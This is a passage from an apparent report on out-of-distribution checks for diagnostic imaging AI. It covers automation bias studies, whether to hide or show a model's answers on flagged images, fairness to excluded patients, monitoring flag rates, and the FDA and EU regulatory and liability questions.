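| None found | Everything looks ordinary | Read the image, then consider the model's answer |

The last row may be the most common. In the earlier illustration, 49 of the 68 flags from a good check were false.

An implant far from the suspected disease may still affect the answer, as rulers and annotations did in Anthony and Kamnitsas's tests.

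### The possible responses and their costs

Coleman gives the physician three options: not use the model, require additional validation of its output, or use it with less confidence. Physicians can also retake or correct the image, or use another model validated for patients like theirs.

| Response | When it fits | Time or delay | Extra radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the file | Wrong label or faulty processing | Minutes | None |
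| Repeat the image | Poor acquisition | Minutes, or days if the patient has gone home | Yes for X-rays, mammograms and CT |
| Use another model | Its developer tested it on similar patients | Minutes, if the hospital has it | None |
| Forgo the model | A clinician can read the image well without it | Any reading time the model would have saved | None |
| Validate the output | A wrong answer could change treatment | Minutes for a second reader, often days for another scan | Only if the extra test uses it |
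| Use it with lower confidence | A mistake would do little harm | A little extra reading time | None |

Repeating an image makes most sense when taking a new one is easy and safe. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) considers health apps whose users may upload poor recordings or photographs, and in most of its tests the best detectors excluded unsuitable data with over 95% accuracy. Those users can easily take another photograph. A repeat mammogram exposes the woman to radiation again, and if the flag was false, the first image had no fault to correct. The new image might then pass only because its score happened to be slightly lower. Physicians should therefore repeat an X-ray only if they would want a better image for their own reading.

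A second model helps only if its developer tested it on enough patients similar to the one flagged. If both models were trained only on images of adults, their agreement about a child is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

A physician loses least by setting the model aside where good human readers are already in place. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of a method that uses the model's answer alone when the model is certain and otherwise sends the mammogram to two radiologists, as happens with every examination in the ordinary programme. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used half of 41,469 past screening examinations to set thresholds and tested the method on the rest.

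The model handled 38% of examinations alone. The combined method found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and both recalled about 24 women per 1,000. The model's AUROC for cancer was 96% when it was certain and 87% when it was uncertain, so its uncertainty did identify cases that were harder for it. But a model's uncertainty about an image is different from how unlike the training data the image is. The study also reused old readings by radiologists who did not know that a model had passed the case to them, and knowing this can change how people read.

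Supplementary validation usually means a second reader or another test. The second reader should form an opinion before seeing the model's answer, or the same wrong answer could mislead both readers. Another scan provides stronger evidence but may expose the patient to radiation and cause delay. If the extra work amounts to a full diagnosis, the model has contributed little, except perhaps by pointing to an area that deserves attention.

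### Can physicians lower their confidence?

A physician advised to use an answer "with lower confidence" still doesn't know how much lower. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia before seeing the model's answer. The table shows what that estimate should be afterwards, depending on how often the model is right about flagged images with pneumonia and about those without it.

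| Model's accuracy on such images | Chance after "pneumonia" | Chance after "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 5% |
| 70% | 50% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |

A flag doesn't tell the physician which row applies. Without an error rate for similar images, the physician has to guess.

Physicians also find it hard to disregard a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured it in ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool from Lunit. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked a false finding in another 14.

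For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from ten cancers caught to five or six. Eye tracking showed that fixations per second on these cases fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44, so less searching probably doesn't explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

With the tool, the readers' median specificity on the false findings improved from 21% to 39%. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests one reason. The tool put three marks on a normal mammogram, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked a false finding on it without the tool, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers may also have been less inclined to recall women in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity.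 All ten used the tool in that round, so the results can't be used to separate this from the tool's effect.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found a similar effect with simulated AI results on chest X-rays. Without AI, five radiologists missed 2.7% of a set of lung cancers. When the same images came with a false "normal" result, the radiologists missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. The set contained only four cancers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase was large in every version.

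Experience helps physicians avoid being misled by wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how wrong suggestions changed the results.

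| Readers' experience | Mammograms put in the right category | Brain scans rated unremarkable despite a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Fell from 79.7% to 19.8% | Fell from 63.3% to 23.3% |
| Moderate | Fell from 81.3% to 24.8% | Fell from 60.0% to 46.7% |
| A lot | Fell from 82.3% to 45.5% | Stayed at 63.3% |

The very experienced readers resisted false aneurysm findings, while Taib and colleagues' experienced readers missed cancers that the tool had not marked. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that, according to Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, experienced radiologists in the mammography study handled false marks well but were vulnerable when the tool missed something. A flagged image on which the model finds nothing may therefore be the most dangerous kind, because the physician has no mark to question.

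How a hospital records the model's answer may also matter. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. Radiologists raised slightly more false alarms on the misleading cases when the result would stay (86.0% compared with 80.5%), perhaps because they didn't want a record of disagreeing with the AI. A hospital could keep flagged answers out of the patient's file, but it would still need to store them elsewhere to measure how well the model does on flagged patients.

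Readers in these experiments got no warning about the particular answers that were wrong, so the results show how strongly a wrong answer influences readers, but not how much a flag would reduce that influence.

### Hiding the answer or showing it under a warning

If physicians can't reliably discount a model's answer, the hospital could hide it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians reviewed written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have none, one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each disease had its own treatment.

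Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the diseases for which the model's prediction was eligible to be hidden.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
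|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it. Clinicians may also have focused on the diseases for which the model still gave a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the group that had used them also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

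A similarity check differs from this experiment in two ways. First, it flags the whole image, so a hospital would hide every finding. The rise in missed treatments might then be smaller, because no remaining predictions would draw attention away from the hidden ones. Second, Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of those they hid were correct. A similarity check does not use the true diagnoses, so most of the predictions for flagged images may be correct, and hiding them would remove a lot of useful advice.

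The most direct comparison of hiding a model's answer with warning that it is uncertain comes from a study of wildlife photographs. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether an animal was present in photographs for which a model's prediction was uncertain. Participants saw the model's answer, a message that the model had deferred, both or neither. The table shows how often they were right. The figures in the last column are approximate, calculated from the paper's averages.

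| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

The message helped whether or not people saw the model's answer, possibly because it made them concentrate harder. Showing the answer did harm, but Bondi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which the model was right only half the time, so its answers were worthless overall. They don't expect the result to hold for every task or level of expertise.

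Whether to hide flagged answers depends on how often they are wrong. Let g be the gain in a physician's accuracy from seeing a right answer, h the loss from seeing a wrong one, and e the share of flagged answers that are wrong. If hiding an answer left physicians as accurate as they are without AI, showing it would be better on average when

e < g / (g + h).

Suppose a physician is right about 85% of flagged patients without the model, 92% when shown a right answer from it and 60% when shown a wrong one. Then g is 7 points and h is 25, so the hospital should show the model's answers if fewer than 22% of them are wrong. Showing them would raise accuracy only to 85.6% at the 20% error rate in the earlier illustration, and would lower it to 79.2% at a 40% error rate. The formula counts all mistakes as equally harmful, so a hospital that worried most about missed cancers would hide the answers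 at a lower error rate.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, reached a compatible result. Hiding poor predictions helped more when the human was more accurate than the model, and showing every prediction was better when the model was more accurate. But the human decisions were simulated, and Jabbour and colleagues' experiment shows that real clinicians who learn that a model has deferred may not behave as they would without AI.

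A reasonable compromise is for physicians to record their own reading of a flagged image before the software shows the model's answer. They would have a written opinion to compare with the answer, and a "normal" result could not lead them to end their first search early. This takes extra time, and none of these studies compared it with showing the answer immediately. When missing a disease would be very harmful and the model has no track record on similar images, it seems safer not to show the answer.

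### Warnings about unusual images

Very little research has tested the kind of warning a similarity check would give. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed mock-ups to four radiologists and four other physicians, who each assessed 26 chest X-rays for pneumonia with suggestions from an AI model. Some suggestions came with a warning about unusually high or low confidence, an odd explanation, or an image unlike the training data. The researchers picked the unusual images by hand, choosing X-rays that looked like children's and had large black borders.

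Each physician saw only a few of these images. The warning was a short phrase with a red box, and a longer version added examples of typical training images. All four non-radiologists wanted such warnings in future, and three of them said the warnings had improved how they used the AI. Only one of the four radiologists agreed with either statement. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is less reliable.

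Participants were just as divided in the interviews. Four said they disregarded the AI's suggestion because of the warning. One found it useful to know that the model had seen few children, while another called such a warning "more of a nuisance than anything", and a third had to read it several times to understand it. Nobody found the examples of training images useful. The model's suggestions were right for some of the flagged images and wrong for others, so a physician who ignored all of them would have missed some correct ones.

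A follow-up experiment with 33 radiologists measured accuracy, but it tested only warnings about high and low confidence. Radensky and colleagues chose these because radiologists had liked them best and the other warnings needed redesigning. Each radiologist rated chest X-rays, first without the AI's suggestion and then with it. Nine images had confidence warnings where relevant, and nine had none. The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. On average, the radiologists had already been right about seven of the eight images for which the AI's confidence was extremely high or low, so there was little room for improvement.

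Radensky and colleagues also cite an experiment by Suresh and colleagues that gave people information about a model's training data. When the image was abnormal, participants were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but their accuracy didn't improve. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* found that users trusted health models more when shown a score based on out-of-distribution detection. More trust isn't evidence of better decisions, and it could do harm when the check misses an unusual image.

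A brief search found no later trial in which clinicians received warnings about unusual images. It is therefore unknown whether a flag from a similarity check would make physicians more accurate.

Any benefit could also fade if staff see too many warnings and begin to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. If 49 of every 68 flags are false, five flags in a row will all be false about one time in five. Three of the eight physicians in the mock-up study said at least one type of alert slowed them down. Participants saw far more alerts than they would in normal work, but only for about 50 minutes, so the study can't show how they would react after months.

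Hospitals can reduce the number of flags that reach physicians. Flags for a wrong view or a cropped chest should go to the technician while the patient is still in the room, so the image can be retaken. If a new scanner causes fifty flags in a day, one notice to the department is more useful than fifty messages. Physicians would then mostly see flags that require a medical judgement.

### Fairness to flagged patients

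Withholding a model from some patients may deny them a benefit that others receive. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) argue that hospitals should sometimes use a model for the groups it serves well and temporarily exclude the others. A model can be much less accurate for groups with little training data, so using it on them can cause harm. But in the authors' view, if hospitals wait until it works equally well for everyone, people in well-represented groups will die unnecessarily.

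Coleman summarises two examples from Vandersluis and Savulescu. The first is a model that predicts the course of breast cancer and was trained only on women's data, because the disease is much rarer in men. Vandersluis and Savulescu would use it for women and withhold it from men. They find the second case, a model for skin disease, less clear. Most of its training data come from light-skinned people, and it gives more false positives for people with darker skin. Those patients would see specialists more often as a result, so using the model might not leave them worse off.

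*Generalization*, a 2024 article in npj Digital Medicine, argues that a hospital that withholds models from under-represented patients could repeatedly exclude people who already receive worse care, because marginalised groups are more likely to be missing from training data. The article applies this objection especially to exclusions based on social categories rather than biological differences, though it notes that the two can interact.

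Exclusion is meant to be temporary, and hospitals can collect more diverse data in the meantime, but this justifies exclusion only if somebody does collect the data. A manufacturer may have little commercial reason to improve a model for a small group, and if hospitals never run the model on excluded patients, nobody will learn whether it has become safe for them. Hospitals could test this without affecting anyone's care by running the model on these patients without showing physicians its answers, then comparing those answers with the final diagnoses.

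In reply, Coleman proposes judging each patient's image instead of the patient's group. A man whose image resembles the model's data could then still benefit, and a woman whose image is unusual would get a warning. This avoids some needless exclusions, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Anthony and Kamnitsas's results for women suggest that a check built on a network trained only on men might flag many women without using their sex, so hospitals should still compare flag rates between groups.

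How much flagged patients lose depends on the care they get instead. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain AI result, but two radiologists would then have read their mammograms, which is the standard of care. In a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative might be a long wait or no expert reading at all, so even a less accurate model could be better than nothing. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found in a simulation that hiding a realistic model's poor predictions often made joint decisions fairer, but this also depends on a capable human taking over.

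Selective deployment seems fair when the alternative is at least as good for the excluded patients as the model would be. To judge this, a hospital needs to know how accurate both the model and the alternative are for those patients. Knowing how many patients from their group were in the training data isn't enough.

### A child's chest X-ray

Suppose a four-year-old with a cough and fever has a chest X-ray at a hospital that uses the adult tool from the Freiburg study. The image is sharp and the child is correctly positioned. The tool is cleared only for patients aged 14 and older, so the age rule flags the child, and the image comparison also flags the small chest. There is no reason to repeat the X-ray, because a second image would show the same small chest.

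The physician might still run the tool and treat its answer with caution. In Freiburg, it gave a negative answer for 74% of children aged 2 to 6 who had no relevant finding, and it detected 87.5% of findings across all the ages tested. If those rates apply here and 20 of 100 children in that age group have a finding, the tool would give about 18 correct positive answers and 21 false ones, so more than half of its positive answers would be wrong. About 96% of its negative answers would be right, but a negative answer for every child would already be right 80% of the time.

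The physician would do better to skip the tool and ask a radiologist who regularly reads children's X-rays, remotely if necessary. If nobody can read the image soon, the physician should act on the child's symptoms and examination and get the expert reading later. A model validated for children would also help if its test data included enough four-year-olds. The software should display "Not analysed: patient is under 14" rather than leave the result blank, because a physician might mistake a blank result for an all-clear.

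A physician could decide differently for a 15-year-old with a flagged image. The tool is cleared for that age, and its false-alarm rate in the older Freiburg children was only about 10%. If the physician finds no other cause for the flag, they could read the X-ray before consulting the tool.

### A mammogram from a new machine

Suppose a breast-screening centre replaces its mammography machine, and on the first morning the check flags 45 of 50 women. With so many flags from one machine, the equipment is probably the cause. Technical staff should compare the image-processing settings with those that the AI tool's manufacturer specifies. If the settings are wrong and the machine has kept the raw data, they can reprocess the images without exposing anyone to more radiation.

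If the settings are right, repeating the mammograms on the same machine would achieve nothing. Repeating them on an older machine would expose the women to more radiation because of a problem that may not affect the diagnosis. The radiologists can read the new images, so the women don't need to come back.

The centre should hide the tool's answers for now, rather than use them with lower confidence, and have two radiologists read each mammogram. The main danger is that the tool misses more cancers with no sign that anything is wrong. Mistakes of this kind cut sensitivity from 71% to 39% in Taib and colleagues' study. Hall reports Clauser's warning that even a software update to a mammography machine can change an AI system's performance, and that experienced radiologists who are used to good results might not notice. If the centre normally uses the tool as one of its two readers, it will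 need another radiologist, which may delay results.

Clauser recommends regular testing on a separate set of images representative of the institution's own patients. After installing a new machine, the centre could run the tool with its answers hidden and would soon see whether it marks many more normal mammograms than before. Measuring missed cancers takes much longer, because at the Dutch rate of 6.6 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, collecting 100 cancers would take about 15,000 examinations. The centre should ask the manufacturer for results from other hospitals with the same machine, and start showing the tool's answers again once those results include enough cancers to establish that it still finds them.

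## Running the check in a hospital: upkeep, monitoring and regulation

Once the check is running, a hospital can learn how many of its patients the check flags and how often the diagnostic model is wrong about them. This requires staff to keep records of both flagged and unflagged patients.

### What to record for each flag

| Entry | What to note with it | What it helps the hospital do |
|---|---|---|
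| Score | Threshold, scanner, and versions of the check and the model | Adjust the threshold |
| Likely cause | "None found", if nobody finds one | Separate faults that staff can fix from unusual patients |
| Action taken | Whether the physician saw the model's answer, and when | Count the decisions that changed after a flag |
| Final diagnosis | The model's answer, even if the software hid it | Measure how often the model was wrong |

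The final diagnosis is the hardest entry to complete, because it may depend on a biopsy or scan months later, and some patients never get a firm diagnosis.

The hospital should also follow up a random sample of unflagged patients, so that it can compare their error rate with that of flagged patients. If the model was wrong about 20% of flagged patients and 8% of the others, as in the earlier illustration, then with 50 patients in each group the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 25 percentage points. The hospital couldn't rule out that the model was no more likely to be wrong about flagged patients than about the others. With 200 in each group, the interval would run from about 5 to 19 points.

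A check that correctly flags patients for whom the model does badly may still not help them, because physicians might have caught the model's mistakes anyway. To test whether the flags help, the hospital could record them for a few months without showing them to physicians, then compare physicians' accuracy on flagged patients before and after the flags become visible. Other changes during those months could distort the comparison, but it would probably still reveal a large benefit or harm.

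Knowing the likely causes of flags helps a hospital decide which kinds to drop. If pacemakers account for a third of the flags and the model does as well on those patients as on others, the pacemaker flags are mostly a nuisance. For a rarer implant, one hospital may take years to collect enough patients to make this comparison. Coleman suggests testing Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA) in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million veterans at 1,380 facilities. A network of that size could pool its records to collect enough cases.

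### When flags point to a wider change

A sudden rise in flags often means something has changed for many patients at once. The rise is easier to notice if the hospital counts flags separately for each scanner.

Suppose a hospital has five scanners that each take 20 images a day, and the check normally flags 5% of them. A software update raises one scanner's rate to 30%, so the hospital's daily total rises from about five flags to about ten. A common rule sounds an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 12 or more flags for the whole hospital and 4 or more for one scanner. After the update, the hospital-wide count would trigger an alarm on only about 30% of days, compared with about 89% for the scanner's own count. However, counting each scanner separately produces more false alarms, with at least one of the five counts triggering an alarm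 by chance about every 13 days.

Counting flags also ignores how high each score is. Zamzmi and colleagues, the FDA-led group mentioned at the start, instead averaged the scores of each day's images. They applied statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to notice when a production line goes wrong. One of their methods was the three-standard-deviation rule. The other, a cumulative sum, adds up small deviations from day to day:

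Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k).

Here xᵢ is the average score on day i, μ₀ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit, commonly four standard deviations. If a new scanner raises the daily average by 1.5 standard deviations, S grows by about 1 standard deviation a day and passes the limit on about the fifth day. The three-standard-deviation rule would take 15 days on average to detect the same change, because only about 7% of days would cross its threshold.

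Zamzmi and colleagues based their chest X-ray check on the same public collection as CheXnet. For CT, they used slices shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. They simulated 60 days of 100 images each. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were unlike the reference. In the second month, the share rose to 3–5% in the CT test and 2–4% in the test with images other than chest X-rays. The table gives the results for single images and the delay before the cumulative sum detected the change.

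| Unlike images | Flagged | Familiar images passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices in the wrong plane | 98.5% | 88.4% | Two days |
| Images other than chest X-rays | 98.4% | 99.1% | None |
| Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 82.6% | Not simulated |

In the CT simulation, the three-standard-deviation rule triggered an alarm on day 34. Most later days stayed within its limits even though dissimilar slices kept arriving, so a hospital relying on the rule might have dismissed the alarm as a temporary fluctuation.

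The CT result is less impressive than it looks, because the network had learned from labelled examples of slices in the wrong plane, whereas the chest X-ray network had no examples of unlike images. An autoencoder used in place of the CT network caught only 1.4% of the wrong slices. The rule for single images would falsely flag about 0.3% of familiar images, those outside three standard deviations, if scores followed a normal distribution, but in these tests it flagged between 0.9% and 17.4%. A hospital should therefore set its alarm limits from rates it has measured.

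Zamzmi and colleagues stress that their method can't identify the cause of a change. When children's X-rays set off the alarm, the cause could have been the patients' age, the hospital or the way staff took the images. The "likely cause" entries would help here. They did not examine what to do after an alarm.

### Using physicians' answers to improve the check

Newer work tries to improve a check while it is in use. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses physicians' answers about a few images to adjust later scores. It works on top of an existing check and doesn't retrain any network. The steps below use reversed scores, so a higher score means less resemblance to the model's data.

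1. The software keeps the scores of all images so far and finds the boundary that best divides them into a low group and a high group.
2. It asks a physician about images just below the boundary, because the worst mistake is to pass an unfamiliar disease. It may ask about at most 5% of images.
3. The physician gives a diagnosis. The software stores the image's feature vector as "known" if the diagnostic model covers that disease and "unknown" if it doesn't.
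4. The software compares each new image with the stored ones and adjusts its score.

The adjusted score is

s′ = s + 0.08 × (u − v + H),

where u is the cosine similarity to the closest "unknown" image and v the similarity to the closest "known" one. H is zero unless the larger of the two is at least 0.8. It is then 1 if the closest image is "unknown" and −1 if it is "known". With u = 0.85 and v = 0.70, the score rises by 0.092. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.60, the gap is the same but the score rises by only 0.012, so most of the adjustment comes from close matches.

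Ye and colleagues tested this on two collections of skin images and two of microscope images, with some diseases left out of the diagnostic model's training. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better. The middle column gives results for the same adjustment when the images for review are picked at random.

| Images | No feedback | 5% reviewed, chosen at random | 5% reviewed, chosen near the boundary |
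|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 4 known diagnoses | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin, 40 known diagnoses | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| Bowel tissue | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Breast tissue | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Average | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 81.9%. Nearly all of the improvement in FPR95 came from two of the four collections, and three in five unfamiliar images still passed on average. Choosing images near the boundary was only about two points better than choosing at random, and it was worse on bowel tissue. The small difference is convenient for hospitals because a random sample can also be used to estimate error rates, whereas a sample from near the boundary would give biased estimates.

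The workload looks manageable. At 100 images a day, reviewing 5% means five reviews, and on the first skin collection, reviewing about 1% gave most of the gain in AUROC. But the test used the benchmark's labels in place of physicians' answers, so every answer was immediate and matched the label. When Ye and colleagues replaced these labels with the software's own guesses, average FPR95 was 70.4%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the quality of the answers.

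CHILD also has a drawback as a similarity check, because the physician's answer is about the disease rather than the look of the image. If a new scanner produces an X-ray of ordinary pneumonia, the software stores it as "known" and becomes more likely to pass other images from that scanner, even though nobody has measured the model's accuracy on them. A hospital using this method should store an image as "known" only after someone has tested the model on enough images of that kind.

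### What to redo after a change

A check is tied to particular versions of the model, the data and its own software. Coleman notes that DSA could be used with changing training data only if the manufacturer periodically repeated the feature extraction.

| What changed | What to redo | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, but not its data | Error rates on the test images; also the feature vectors, score and threshold if the check uses the model's own layers | Feature vectors from a separate encoder |
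| The training or test data | Feature vectors for added images, removal of dropped ones, then the score, threshold and tests of the check | The encoder |
| The hospital's scanner or its settings | Tests of the model and the check on the new images | The reference images and threshold, until the model has done well on the new images |
| The check's encoder or score | Everything, including the final test on new types of unlike image | The list of mismatches that staff expect |

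DSA wouldn't use the diagnostic model's own features, so updating the model's parameters wouldn't change any DSA score. That saves work, but the check also couldn't show that the new version performs worse than the old one on some images.

After any update, it is sensible to run the same few hundred stored images through the old and new versions and look at each image whose result changed. Records from different versions should stay separate, or a drop in flags caused by an update could look like an improvement in the patients' images.

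If the check is part of an authorised device, the manufacturer may also need the regulator's agreement to change it. In the US, the manufacturer can get this agreement in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan states which modifications the manufacturer will make to a device and how it will assess them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on these plans. A yearly update of the reference images would probably suit such a plan. A check that changes with each physician's answer, as CHILD does, would be harder to describe in advance.

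### Does the check need FDA approval?

Coleman writes that DSA needs no FDA approval because it judges whether a device suits a patient and does not perform the medical function itself, but this is doubtful.

US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that supports clinical decisions from this definition, but only if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists the criteria.

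| The software must | Would a similarity check qualify? |
|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image | No |
| Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms or test results | Probably not, since it works on the image itself |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Arguably |
| Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation independently | Only if it explains its flags |

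Software has to meet all four criteria, so failing the first is enough to rule out this exemption. But the check is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current guidance, gives the example of software that scans retinas to control entry to a building, which is not a device. Likewise, developers who use the FDA's online questionnaire, the *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, learn only that software that analyses medical images "may be a device" and are sent on to another step.

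Coleman's argument therefore has to rest on the purpose of the check. A flag doesn't diagnose anything, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) summarises the guidance as covering functions that analyse images to generate diagnostic recommendations. But the guidance also lists enhancing and manipulating an image among the functions that fail the first criterion, and neither of those produces a diagnosis. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute similarly told Carey that the products the update does not exempt include software that only removes noise from images.

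The case against Coleman seems stronger. The check would examine a patient's scan to help a physician decide whether to rely on a diagnosis, which a door lock does not do, and Coleman presents the check as a way to protect patients. It would be even harder to argue that the check had no medical purpose if a manufacturer built it into a diagnostic device.

Coleman could still be right in practice. The guidance is not legally binding, and it says that the FDA doesn't currently enforce requirements such as clearance before sale for some software that counts as a device. But not enforcing them would be the FDA's choice, so a vendor should ask the agency before relying on it. A rule that reads only the patient's age from the file header is more likely to meet the first criterion, because it doesn't analyse the image.

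### Rules that are still changing

The FDA issued its final guidance on decision support, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026 and reissued it later that month. Its broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "not for implementation". The draft covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. The FDA placed completing it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Completing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

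Medical devices in the EU must comply with the medical-device regulations, and many must be assessed by an independent organisation called a notified body. AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk must also meet its requirements, which include logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't prescribe a check for unfamiliar images, but such a check could help a manufacturer show that it has dealt with a foreseeable failure.

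An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In 2030, a hospital could therefore still be using an older diagnostic model that the duties don't cover.

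The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI system that is a safety component of a medical device can be high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the term now covers components that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, and excludes quality control unrelated to safety. A similarity check sold as a safeguard for patients seems to meet this definition, but one sold for tidying up image files might not. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the medical-device rules already protect people well enough that parts of the AI Act will not apply.

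### Checks in devices already on sale

Public records don't reliably show which authorised devices already check for unfamiliar images. A manufacturer can include a check without describing it, and public summaries often omit more basic facts, such as the number of test sites. A summary that doesn't mention a check is therefore weak evidence that the device lacks one.

A hospital will probably learn more by asking the manufacturer what happens when the device receives an X-ray of a knee, a side view or an X-ray of a child. If the device rejects such images, the hospital should ask what share of each type it catches, how many ordinary images it rejects by mistake, and what the physician sees on the screen.

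### Who answers for harm

It is unclear who would be liable if a patient came to harm after a physician ignored a flag or the check failed to raise one. Coleman says lawsuits may result when a device performs badly on real patients, but does not discuss how a similarity check would affect them. The FDA's decision-support guidance covers which software counts as a device, not who is liable for mistakes. The discussion below is therefore reasoning about who might be held responsible, and the answer will vary between countries.

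A physician who ignores a flag and follows the model's wrong answer may find the decision hard to defend, because the record shows the warning. But ignoring a flag isn't necessarily careless if most flags are false alarms. Whether the physician looked for a cause and had a reason to trust the answer would probably matter more, so a short note recording this at the time could protect both the patient and the physician.

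If the check fails to flag an unusual image, the vendor's responsibility may depend on what it promised. A vendor that advertised protection against unusual images would be more open to blame than one that had told the hospital its check missed most pacemakers. The hospital would also have to explain its decisions if it had raised the threshold for flagging images to save staff time, or had left the check unchanged after replacing a scanner.

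A patient can also be harmed when the check flags an image, the hospital hides the model's correct answer, and a human reader then misses the cancer. In this case the check worked as designed, and the harm came from the decision to withhold the model.

Contracts between the hospital and the companies can settle some of this beforehand. They should name who updates the reference images, who chooses the threshold and who must investigate a run of flags. This is especially important when a separate vendor hosts the check, because the hospital, the model's manufacturer and the vendor could each assume that another was monitoring it.
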